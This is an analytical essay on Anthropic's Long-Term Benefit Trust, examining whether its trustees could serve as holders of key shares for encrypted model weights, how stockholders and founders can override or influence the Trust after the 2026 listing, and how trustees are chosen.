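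Trustees with no financial stake in the company have one less reason to agree to its requests, but that alone doesn't motivate them to do the job well. Fried and Reiter of Harvard argue that no company can reward people for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit the way they measure profit. Trustees who handled a key share carelessly might risk little besides their reputations.

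The Trust is long-lived as an institution, but its individual trustees are not long-serving. Ries writes that the Trust protects Anthropic's mission "in perpetuity". Trustees, however, serve one-year terms, and of the five whom Anthropic appointed in 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah was still serving in January 2026. Dario Amodei was chief executive throughout, so he has outlasted most of the trustees so far. If trustees held a secret key to the weights, each change of trustee would also mean handing over access to it.

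### The case against a mission trust

1. A keyholder cannot judge a request without knowing what the model can do and what the company intends to do with it. This is an inference.
2. The trustees depend on the company for most of that knowledge. Morley and colleagues describe their right to information and its exceptions, but the dependence is an inference.
3. The company designed the Trust and chose its first trustees, and people rarely design a check that would stop them when they most want to act. Anthropic confirms the facts. The generalisation is an inference.
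4. The public did not elect the trustees and cannot remove them. Fried and Reiter hold a broader version of this, calling such people "agents without principals".
5. Commercial pressure wears down structures that put a mission ahead of profit. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, holds this about AI companies, as does *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

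This would imply that the trustees will usually approve what the company asks, and that nobody can correct their mistakes on the public's behalf. No named author draws this conclusion about a trust that holds the keys to model weights.

Tallarita wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and then taken him back. According to its abstract, the article offers five lessons and "one dire warning". Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his conclusion that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board concerned with safety to "pull the plug". He thought that even inventive company structures could not replace public control of catastrophic risks in the long term. Fried and Reiter cite Tallarita's article for the view that AI companies' need for large investments makes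 the profit motive hard to restrain.

This criticism is narrower than premise 5 might suggest. Tallarita was writing about boards, and he accepted that good corporate governance could help until governments took over. One could agree and still give a mission trust a temporary key share. But his point about pulling the plug also applies to keys, since withholding a share does not stop a model that is already running.

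*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains how the pressure works. Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping those commitments. Each small stockholder knows that one decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome, so each feels little responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the more profitable policy before a bidder appears.

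The Class T share is a fairly good defence against that kind of bidder, who could buy all the ordinary stock and still not elect most of the board, at least while the Trust kept its powers. But the chapter argues that the greater threat to AI companies comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees with equity and the large technology companies that supply money and computing power. AI companies cannot easily replace either group, and both gain from higher profits. Taking power away from ordinary stockholders does not reduce the superstakeholders' influence. This is a problem for a keyholder because the employees who explained a request to the trustees, and who ran the machines that combined the key shares, would often own stock in the company.

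Still, a staff threat to leave may work less well against a keyholder than against a board. OpenAI's staff had leverage when they threatened to leave for Microsoft because the company was worth little without them. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat to trustees who withheld a key share, and could take their know-how with them, but leaving would not unlock the weights. The locked model would grow more outdated each month, which would be bad for the company but might be acceptable if the purpose was to prevent a dangerous use of that particular model.

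Fried and Reiter argue that people in the trustees' position may do too much, as well as too little, which is what most scholars expect. Doing too much could harm both investors and the trustees' own mission. Their evidence comes from only two cases, the conduct of the directors at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Trustees who held the keys would do too much if, for example, they distrusted the chief executive and refused to unlock a model that engineers urgently needed to repair.

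They also doubt that restraint at one company achieves much, because rivals without such a body will take up whatever it gives up. This is a serious objection to using a key share to delay a product, since customers could buy a similar one elsewhere. It is a much weaker objection to using the share to prevent theft or insider capture, because whether Anthropic's own leaders can misuse its model doesn't depend on whether rivals show restraint.

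The objection about elections concerns legitimacy rather than competence. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, raises it against Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to follow. It argues that the constitution leaves the final decision with Anthropic and appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. One can extend the argument to the trustees, because at most five people, chosen by their predecessors, would decide on humanity's behalf when a model may run. In comments reported in *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic’s new ad* (Case Western Reserve University, 2026), the law professor Anat Alon-Beck asks who has the authority and the accountability to resolve conflicts between Anthropic's mission and its profits. A key share would give the trustees more authority without making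 them more accountable.

A defender can reply that nobody elected the chief executive either, and that a keyholder with one share can only refuse. This reply is convincing when the trustees block a secret or unlawful use, but weaker when they cut off a service the public relies on, because refusing then has effects as large as deciding to act.

The company's role in designing the Trust seems less damaging. Before adopting the Trust, Anthropic asked outside lawyers, including Noah Feldman of Harvard Law School, to look for weaknesses in the design, although they too were working for the company. Rulers and companies have often agreed to restraints that they helped to write. Whether they can loosen those restraints later matters more.

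### The case for a smaller role

A mission trust could also influence custody without deciding alone. It could appoint the keyholders, audit them, receive notice before anyone unlocks the weights, or hold one key share among several. Nobody appears to have proposed any of these arrangements for AI weights, so most of the argument for them is inference:

1. Trustees are better at choosing people and considering long-range questions than at assessing technical requests at short notice. This is an inference, although Anthropic also expected the Trust to stay out of day-to-day decisions.
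2. Several keyholders who make their mistakes independently are safer than one. This is an inference from probability, and it fits the wish of Davidson and his co-authors to spread access and oversight.
3. People can review a decision more honestly if they did not make it. This is an inference from the ordinary reasons for auditing.
4. The Trust already elects directors and has had a right to advance notice, so a role of the same kind would be easier to add than sole control. Morley and colleagues describe these powers. The claim about ease is an inference.

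If these premises are right, a mission trust should help supervise the custody of weights but not be the only outside party whose consent matters.

A small calculation shows why several keyholders might do better. Suppose management wants to unlock a model and needs the consent of one outside keyholder, who judges wrongly one time in ten. The outsider will then approve 10% of improper requests and block 10% of proper ones. Now suppose there are three outside keyholders, each equally fallible, and management needs any two of them. At least two of the three will make the same mistake with probability

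3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Both error rates fall from 10% to 2.8%. Requiring all three to agree would cut wrongful approvals to 0.1% but raise wrongful refusals to about 27%, so simply adding vetoes is a bad solution.

However, if a mission trust appoints the other two and they follow its lead, the error rate goes back to 10%. If all three rely on the same misleading briefing from the company, it could be much higher. Hart and Zingales's account of small stockholders suggests that a keyholder who is one of several may also feel less responsible for the outcome and approve a doubtful request, assuming someone else will object.

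The possible roles also give the trust quite different amounts of influence. An audit comes after the event, so it might reveal a habit of careless approvals but could not recover a copied file. If the trust had appointed the keyholders it was auditing, it would also be judging its own choices. Appointing keyholders gives the trust more influence, but it works slowly, much as electing directors does.

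A right to advance notice is more useful if the keyholders enforce it. Fried and Reiter report that under Anthropic's charter as it stood in spring 2026, the Trust was entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions. If the keyholders refused to release their shares of the key until the trustees confirmed they had received notice five days earlier, an executive who concealed a plan from the trustees would only delay the unlocking. But engineers sometimes need a model within hours, for example to deal with an attack, and an exception for emergencies would give anyone trying to avoid the rule an obvious excuse.

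### Four questions that divide the three views

**Can investors undo the trust?** Anthropic's structure has included a stockholder override, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch." The commentator Zach Stein-Perlman has argued that it might leave the Trust powerless. Fried and Reiter think investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism. They see it mainly as a deterrent to unreasonable conduct, which would make it a useful protection against trustees who refused every request. But trustees who expect investors to override them may give way before any vote. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and Tallarita also discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit.

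Stockholders can vote away the trustees' legal rights, but the trustees would still have their key share, a secret number, until they handed it over voluntarily or under a court order. The company might not need the share if it already had the weights unlocked on its own machines and the hardware allowed copying, because it could then encrypt them again under a new key. The case for a mission trust as a decisive keyholder therefore depends on technical protection as well as a limit on the stockholders' override. A trust that held one share among several would be less critical, since removing it would still leave other outsiders in place.

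**Can founders steer the trust?** Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive, and consider their views, when they appoint a new trustee. This gives the chief executive, whose requests a keyholder would most need to refuse, a say in who holds the key, although consultation is not a veto and may help the trustees find good candidates. If founders can in practice steer the choice, giving the trust a key share would offer little protection against insider capture, and letting the trustees appoint other keyholders would extend the founders' influence to more of the shares.

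The terms of a trust cannot show whether its trustees will act under pressure. A refusal that cost the company money or angered its leaders would be good evidence that they will. Years of agreement could mean either that the company had behaved well or that the trustees had not looked closely. Fried and Reiter say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis like OpenAI's. They suggest several possible reasons: Anthropic's youth, the people involved, the closer alignment between trustees and investors, the limits on the Trust's power, and the override. Several of these would not reassure someone who wanted a keyholder able to resist pressure.

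**Can a trust do the job in practice?** The trustees would have to keep a device safe, confirm that each request was genuine, understand it well enough to judge it and answer quickly, perhaps at night. Most of the first trustees Anthropic appointed were running other organisations at the time. Trustees could hire staff or a specialist firm, but then people who owe the mission no duty as trustees would make much of the decision. A mission trust that could not meet these demands would be a poor keyholder even if its trustees were honest, independent and brave, though it might still be good at choosing and supervising someone who could.

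## Whether investors can override or dissolve the Trust

The trustees can refuse the company's requests only while the Trust keeps its powers. When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it gave stockholders a way to change the Trust or end its powers without the trustees' consent. Since the listing in November 2026, outside investors probably cannot do this without the co-founders' support. However, the exact terms are still unconfirmed, and investors can also influence the company without voting.

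### The override Anthropic disclosed in 2023

Morley and colleagues list three ways to make a change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree to it. This route was open only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of the stockholders agrees to it, whatever the trustees think.

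The stockholder override is the last of these. If the rules had not changed before February 2026, the directors' route closed that month because the Trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors. After that, any material change needed stockholder approval.

The same rules applied to the charter, the Trust Agreement and the main agreements between the Trust and the company. This makes it harder to avoid a strict requirement in one document by amending another.

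Morley and colleagues call the override "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. Trustees choose their own successors, so without an override, investors would have little remedy against trustees who damaged the company while staying within the law. Anthropic also regarded the Trust as an experiment, and investors may have been more willing to accept one they could end.

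The required supermajority was set to increase over time because, as Morley and colleagues explain, experience with the Trust would accumulate and commitment would matter more as the company's technology became more powerful. The override was therefore easiest to use in the early years, when the trustees elected few directors and investors had the least reason to remove them.

Anthropic wrote that the Trust could change without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders agree", but neither Anthropic nor the lawyers gave a percentage at the time. The plural "supermajorities" may mean that several groups of stockholders each had to reach a supermajority, which would be harder than winning one combined vote.

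### Stein-Perlman's critique and the replies

Zach Stein-Perlman's main criticism, on his blog AI Lab Watch, was that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the missing threshold percentage. He argued that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to reach a supermajority easily. Even if investors never used the power, the trustees would know about it and might avoid doing anything the stockholders disliked. He concluded that the public information was consistent with a Trust that was "quite subordinate to stockholders".

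He also took Anthropic's silence as evidence that the Trust's terms were weak, because he thought publishing a few percentages would do the company almost no harm unless they made the Trust look weak. This part of his case is less convincing, since private companies rarely publish their agreements with investors, and Anthropic might have needed those investors' permission to do so. The silence is some evidence of weak terms, but ordinary confidentiality could also explain it.

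Stein-Perlman accepted that other groups might need to intervene if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, and that investors might want reassurance. He asked Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the Trust and to promise to announce any changes. Failing that, he suggested that Anthropic let an auditor read the Trust Agreement and report an opinion.

One reader replied that few boards and governance structures work well, especially in extreme cases, and that outsiders can rarely tell which ones do. He argued that outsiders should therefore expect mediocrity until they see good evidence, even if a company would find it hard to provide. Another reader distinguished a body that is "ineffective by design" from one that is "ineffective in practice". Stein-Perlman feared ineffectiveness by design, and the first reader confirmed that he had meant ineffectiveness in practice.

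The second reader also thought that critics had offered few alternatives, and suggested offering prizes for better governance designs and testing them in organisations where failure would do less harm.

Stein-Perlman later became somewhat less worried. After studying an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, he tentatively concluded that one of its stockholder approval thresholds was reasonable, but he still wanted to see the Trust Agreement.

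### The charter and the Trust Agreement

loops found no provision in the charter in force in October 2026 that let stockholders override the trustees. The charter did allow Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, which would have ended the Trust's right to elect directors, but only with the consent of both the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Delaware law also generally gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights.

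loops concluded that any override had to be in the Trust Agreement, which was then unpublished. Such an override could still defeat the charter's protections. The trustees hold the Class T share under the terms of the Trust Agreement, so stockholders who could rewrite those terms could change the rules for choosing trustees, or require the trustees to consent to the conversion. The trustees would then give the consent that the charter demanded, because they had no choice. This is an inference about how the documents fit together, but it means that the charter alone cannot show whether the Trust is safe.

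Anthropic's listing made the Trust Agreement public. The company filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement on 26 October, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the trust and founder agreements are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Anthropic thus did much of what Stein-Perlman had asked, three years after it created the Trust.

The status of the Voting Agreement is less clear. loops noticed that the October charter referred to this agreement and implied that the Trust was a party to it. It might have bound the trustees to choose directors in a particular way. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but nothing called a Voting Agreement. Private companies' investor voting agreements usually end when the company goes public, so this one may have lapsed. The stockholders' agreement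 may also have replaced parts of it.

Some form of override probably survived the listing. The Standard reports that Anthropic's October filing allowed for the possibility that the Class T stock would disappear, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus also sets separate conditions for amending the Class T arrangements. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the power to override has moved from investors in general to people inside the company.

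Four points remain unconfirmed:

- the size of the majority needed, and whether it still grows over time
- which classes of stock count, and whether each class votes separately
- whether any route to ending the Class T stock still bypasses the trustees
- whether the old Voting Agreement, or a successor, limits the trustees' choice of directors.

The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose if the Class T stock no longer existed. The same would be true if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. This safeguard is modest because the provisions leave directors wide discretion, and the new owner of the Class T stock could choose directors who would use it differently.

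### Who can take the trustees to court

Stockholders who cannot remove the trustees might still sue them. The Trust Agreement lets the company enforce its terms, and gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Stockholders cannot use this right to tell the trustees which directors to elect, as long as the trustees stay within those terms.

The company is unlikely to sue trustees for being too compliant. It acts through its board, and the directors whom the Trust elects and can remove would be reluctant to sue the trustees for any reason.

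Stockholder groups are more independent of the Trust, and some may be large. Morley and colleagues refer to a percentage of "equity", which could include non-voting stock. If it does, Amazon and Google might each qualify alone, since Zinner reports that they hold 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's outstanding stock. An investor with no say in electing directors could then still sue the trustees.

An investor who sued would probably argue that the trustees had ignored the financial part of their purpose. For example, if the trustees held a key share and refused for six months to unlock a finished model, the investor could claim that they had stopped balancing profit against the mission and were obstructing the company. A court might well reject the claim, because the trustees have discretion over how to strike that balance. But a lawsuit would take up their time and make some people unwilling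 to serve as trustees.

Employees could join a group of stockholders only if they owned stock. A dissenting trustee might be able to sue, since trust law ordinarily allows one trustee to take action against another's breach, but the Trust Agreement could restrict this. If three of the five trustees carelessly released a key share, a dissenting trustee would be best placed to object.

### Investors' votes since the listing

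Anthropic now has five classes of stock. It described their rights in the October filing, and Zinner uses the final prospectus to confirm how the general vote is divided.

| Class | Main holders | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
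| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Trust | None, but elects the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None, but votes on certain limited matters | No |

Public investors cannot win a general vote against the founders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A buyers cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that issuing more Class A stock does not alter this, because the Class F share's voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

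Anthropic asked its stockholders in September to approve the new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Enough of these earlier investors evidently agreed, since the structure took effect at the listing. Some may have cared more about being able to sell their shares than about keeping their votes.

The largest business partners have even less voting power than the public. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought stock in a private sale alongside the public offering, and Zinner reports that all of it was Class N. Delaware law would probably give Class N holders a vote on an amendment that harmed their own class, but that vote would not help them end the Trust. Stein-Perlman's fear that Amazon and Google could assemble a supermajority therefore no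 longer applies to the general vote.

Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the new owners would have votes, but they would share the same 49.9% with the existing Class A holders.

#### A worked example

Suppose that an override needed 75% of the general vote. The Class F share would supply 50.1 percentage points, and the founders would need another 24.9 from the Class A holders. As a fraction of the Class A votes, that is

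(75 − 50.1) / 49.9 ≈ 0.499, or about half.

Without the founders, even a unanimous vote by the Class A holders would reach only 49.9%. At a two-thirds threshold, the founders would need about a third of the Class A votes, and at 85% they would need about 70%. The founders would have a veto at either threshold but could not override the Trust on their own.

The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express lists holdings totaling about 1.7 billion shares, including certain stock options. If these came to 15% of the Class A votes, the founders would need only about 41% of the remaining Class A votes to reach the 75% threshold. The calculation also assumes that the threshold applies to all outstanding votes. Small investors often do not vote, so a threshold based on votes cast would be easier to reach.

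The founders may lose their veto if they cannot reach a majority among themselves. Libnanews explains that the Class F vote then generally follows the division of the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. If 75% of the Class A votes favoured an override, so would 75% of the Class F votes, and the override would pass. Seven founders who all vote on a yes-or-no question cannot tie, but an abstention or a departure could produce a deadlock. Some of the founders' decisions also require more than a simple majority, and an override might be one of them.

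The result would change if override votes were counted differently. If an override needed 75% of all stock with a claim on profits, including Class N, the Class F share would not count. Amazon and Google, with 28% between them, could then together block an override but not pass one. If each class had to approve the override separately, the founders could block it through their own class without needing more votes than the other holders. If thezvi is right that the founders need only the employees' support, outside investors may have no part in the decision.

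Employees may take part through Class E stock. Popular AI says the stock carries votes on specified protections, and thezvi says employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity. Rijo reports that employees lose it if they join a rival. These voters may care more about the mission than the average investor does, but they work for the founders, so their vote would be an unreliable check on an override the founders wanted.

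The founders might gain from an override. If the Class T share disappeared and its four board seats passed to the general vote, the Class F share would decide all seven seats instead of three. Investors would then have little protection against the founders, and the Trust would have none. Whether the seats would pass to the general vote depends on the exact terms.

The founders' veto will eventually end. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing. The share can also end in other ways, for example if the founders' company dissolves. If the Trust still exists when the share ends, it keeps its right to elect directors, but the Class A holders alone will decide general matters. Investors would then control any override based on the general vote, and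 anyone buying up Class A stock would have a reason to work out how many votes an override needs.

### Pressure without votes

Amazon and Google have more leverage as suppliers than as stockholders. In 2024, TIME questioned whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from the two companies, which had provided most of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised over the previous year. They have since lost any prospect of outvoting the founders, but Anthropic has become far more dependent on computing power.

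According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the main commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus were to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, whether or not the company used the capacity. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026.

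Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the listing and the private sale raised about $117 billion. Together these would cover the first year's commitments about three and a half times over, but only a little more than a quarter of the total. Anthropic has to earn or borrow the rest, so trustees who delayed its main product for a long time would have to consider whether it could still pay its suppliers.

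The suppliers might not object to a delay. Anthropic owes them the money even if its computers sit idle, so they lose little from a locked model as long as Anthropic remains solvent. They might also hesitate to press one of their largest customers too hard. They would care much more about the trustees' decisions if a long delay put the payments at risk.

Conditions on financing could have a more direct effect. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic has redacted in the published agreement. If a safety delay reduced revenue, Anthropic could miss a target and lose access to funding, even if Google made no threat. By contrast, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. The trustees have little influence over chip deliveries, so such a condition puts much less pressure on them.

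Trouble with a supplier could become costly, as Broadcom's terms show. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for its chips. Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. On $10 billion of notes, the first year's interest would be about $0.93 billion at 9% and $1.36 billion at 13%.

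The listing weakened some of this leverage. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which halved the remaining $20 billion of conditional financing, and AMD bought $2.5 billion against its own commitment. Zinner explains that Anthropic received this $12.5 billion without having to meet the later conditions. He also cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

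Investors who dislike a decision can also sell. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and reduce the value of Class A stock. This warning would make it harder for buyers to complain later that Anthropic had misled them, but it would not stop them from selling when the company announced a costly delay.

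A fall in the share price would affect the people whose support the Trust needs. At the offer price of $83, the founders' 1.7 billion shares were worth about $141 billion, so a 10% fall would cost them about $14 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they would personally lose less, but they would also have less to give. Employees would lose money too, and Anthropic would find it more expensive to hire people with stock or raise capital. If the founders and employees can together override the Trust, investors could influence that decision through the share price, even without a vote.

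Investor pressure has not yet seriously tested the Trust. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects that test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. When Anthropic's stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November, its second day of trading, investors had not yet seen the Trust or its directors block anything valuable.

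## How trustees are chosen and what influence founders have

Outside investors have little direct influence over the trustees, but Anthropic's founders have closer ties to them. The founders run the company that supplies most of the trustees' information, and two founders sat on the board that chose the first trustees. Since the listing, one of the Trust's four directors has also needed approval from a committee that includes one founder.

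### The trustees since 2023

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after what the company called a year-long search. Sitting trustees have chosen every trustee since.

| Trustee | Period | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 to now | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the charity Evidence Action |
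| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Charity executive, later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of RAND |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to now | Head of the Center for a New American Security; former adviser to Senator John McCain |
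| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice |
| Ben Bernanke | June or July 2026 to now | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to now | Harvard astrophysicist and adviser to the US government on defence and technology |

Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment and the departures of Bahl and Robinson on 21 January. Reports differ on when Bernanke started. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) gives July, while *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives June.

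Going by these dates, the Trust has not had five trustees at once since Matheny left in December 2023. It had only three for about fourteen months after Christiano left, for several months in early 2026, and from August to October 2026. During that last period, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the founders' Class F share.

Vacancies change the number of people a chief executive would have to persuade. Suppose the trustees held a key share and decided by a majority of those in office. Suppose also that each trustee would wrongly approve an improper request one time in five, independently of the others. The chance that the Trust as a whole approves it is then:

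- with three trustees, two of whom must agree: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10.4%
- with four trustees, three of whom must agree: 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ ≈ 2.7%
- with five trustees, three of whom must agree: about 5.8%

A group of four trustees is the strictest, because an improper request passes only if three of them wrongly approve it. It would also be the most likely to block a proper request, since two wrong refusals are enough. If each trustee wrongly refused one time in five, the group would block about 18% of proper requests. This figure assumes that the trustees err independently, which is generous because they talk to one another.

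### Terms, pay and conflicts of interest

Zinner reports that, under the final prospectus, a majority of the sitting trustees appoints new trustees after giving advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

This may be looser than the earlier arrangement. In January, Anthropic wrote that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic", and Morley and colleagues described a duty to consult the directors and the chief executive. A duty to give notice is weaker, because the trustees do not have to listen to a reply. The company's leaders still learn the name before the appointment is final, and Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that receives the notice. It is unconfirmed whether the duty to consult also remained in force after the listing.

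A one-year term lets the trustees quickly replace a colleague who is negligent or has acquired a conflict of interest, but it also makes dissent risky. If three of five trustees usually agree, they can decline to renew the other two and choose replacements who share their views, and within a year all five may think alike. A trustee who had refused to release a key share could lose the position this way without anyone having to give a reason. It is unconfirmed whether the trustees can remove a colleague mid-term, and on what grounds.

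The trustees' pay is also unconfirmed. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, quotes a statement in Anthropic's filing that the Trust's arrangements are designed to minimise the trustees' "exposure to our financial performance". That would be consistent with a fixed cash fee but not with a grant of stock. Even a cash fee would give managers some leverage if they could raise, cut or delay it.

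Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but a trustee can acquire one by leaving to work there. Kahn reports that Cuéllar left the Trust in August, about seven months after his appointment, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. In January he had planned to return to Stanford University after leaving the Carnegie Endowment in July. Anthropic said Matheny stepped down to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

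Anthropic's top executives receive much of their pay in stock. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei earned nearly $18 million in 2025, largely in stock and option awards.

Cuéllar's move from the Trust to Anthropic showed other trustees that a senior job may follow their service, and anyone hoping for one has a reason not to annoy the executives who could offer it. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient towards the company while he was a trustee, and his career gave Anthropic obvious reasons to hire him. For a keyholder, the hope of a job is a more serious weakness than owning a few shares, because the chief executive decides whom to hire. A waiting period of a year or two between the Trust and a job at Anthropic would reduce the problem with few drawbacks, but no such rule is known to exist.

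### What self-renewal protects against

Since the trustees choose their own successors, nobody can take over the Trust by winning a stockholder vote. Someone who bought every Class A share could not appoint a trustee, and neither could the founders with their Class F share. A new chief executive would also inherit trustees they had not chosen.

Letting trustees choose their successors does less to prevent them from resembling one another or sharing the founders' outlook. People tend to appoint those they know and respect, and some of the first trustees came from circles the founders knew well. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in December 2023 that Anthropic's leaders were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. At least two of the trustees, Christiano and Robinson, had links to it. GiveWell,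 where Shah had worked, also has many supporters in the movement.

That particular overlap has shrunk. Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs made their careers in foreign policy, economics and physics, and their reputations do not depend on Anthropic's approval. But Christiano was an AI safety researcher, and none of the four present trustees has that background. thezvi writes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees like these may find it socially easier to refuse the founders, but harder to tell when they should refuse a technical request.

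The founders' original choice of trustees also has less influence than it once did, though it still has some. Shah is the only trustee left from 2023, and he was in office for every later appointment. When Fontaine joined, the three serving trustees were all from the original five. Fontaine and Shah were both serving when Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs joined, so each new trustee was chosen by people whom Anthropic's board had chosen, or by their successors.

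This probably affects who is considered as a trustee, but it does not make the trustees loyal to the founders. TIME points out that Sam Altman helped design the OpenAI structure under which directors later dismissed him. Still, someone who thought Anthropic should stop building advanced models would probably never become a trustee, and might decline if asked. When Robinson left, he said in Anthropic's announcement that the company remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". The remark is weak evidence, since departing trustees are usually polite. But a body whose members all begin from that belief may be slow to suspect those leaders of insider capture.

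### The founders' Class F share

The founders' formal power comes from the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. Its owner, Founder LLC, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Each member has one vote, however much stock they own, and Libnanews reports that a majority usually decides how to vote the share. Any four members can therefore normally outvote the other three, and the chief executive cannot control the share alone.

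The number of votes needed for most decisions falls as members leave, from three when there are five members to two when there are three. If the three remaining members included both Amodeis, the brother and sister could make most decisions by themselves.

The Straits Times reports that a member can lose the vote by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed from Founder LLC for "cause". But Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still keep a say. A founder who began with about 243 million shares would then have about 4.9 million left, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price.

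Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Usually the extra votes come with shares the founder owns, so a founder who sells or donates most of them loses influence. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share lets them do so without giving up control of the general vote.

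#### When the founders disagree

When Founder LLC is deadlocked, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, so in effect the ordinary stockholders decide. The founders still have some influence because they can vote their own Class A shares as they like.

Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders' combined holding of roughly 1.7 billion shares is about 10%. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund hold roughly a third of the company in non-voting Class N stock, so the founders have about 15% of the Class A votes. In a deadlock, these votes would count twice, once directly and once through their effect on the Class F share. When the founders agree, their Class A shares and the Class F share together give them nearly 58% of the general vote.

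#### When the Class F share ends

Once Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible members, the founders would normally keep voting control for about eighteen months, because of waiting periods of 90 and 450 days. They could keep it much longer if others can take their places. The Straits Times reported that "co-founders or their successors" count towards the three-member minimum in an early draft of the filing, but who qualifies as a successor is unconfirmed.

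The board will then be split into three staggered groups of similar size, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. With seven directors, the groups would probably have two, two and three members. Stockholders would elect about a third of the board each year instead of electing all the directors they are entitled to choose at once.

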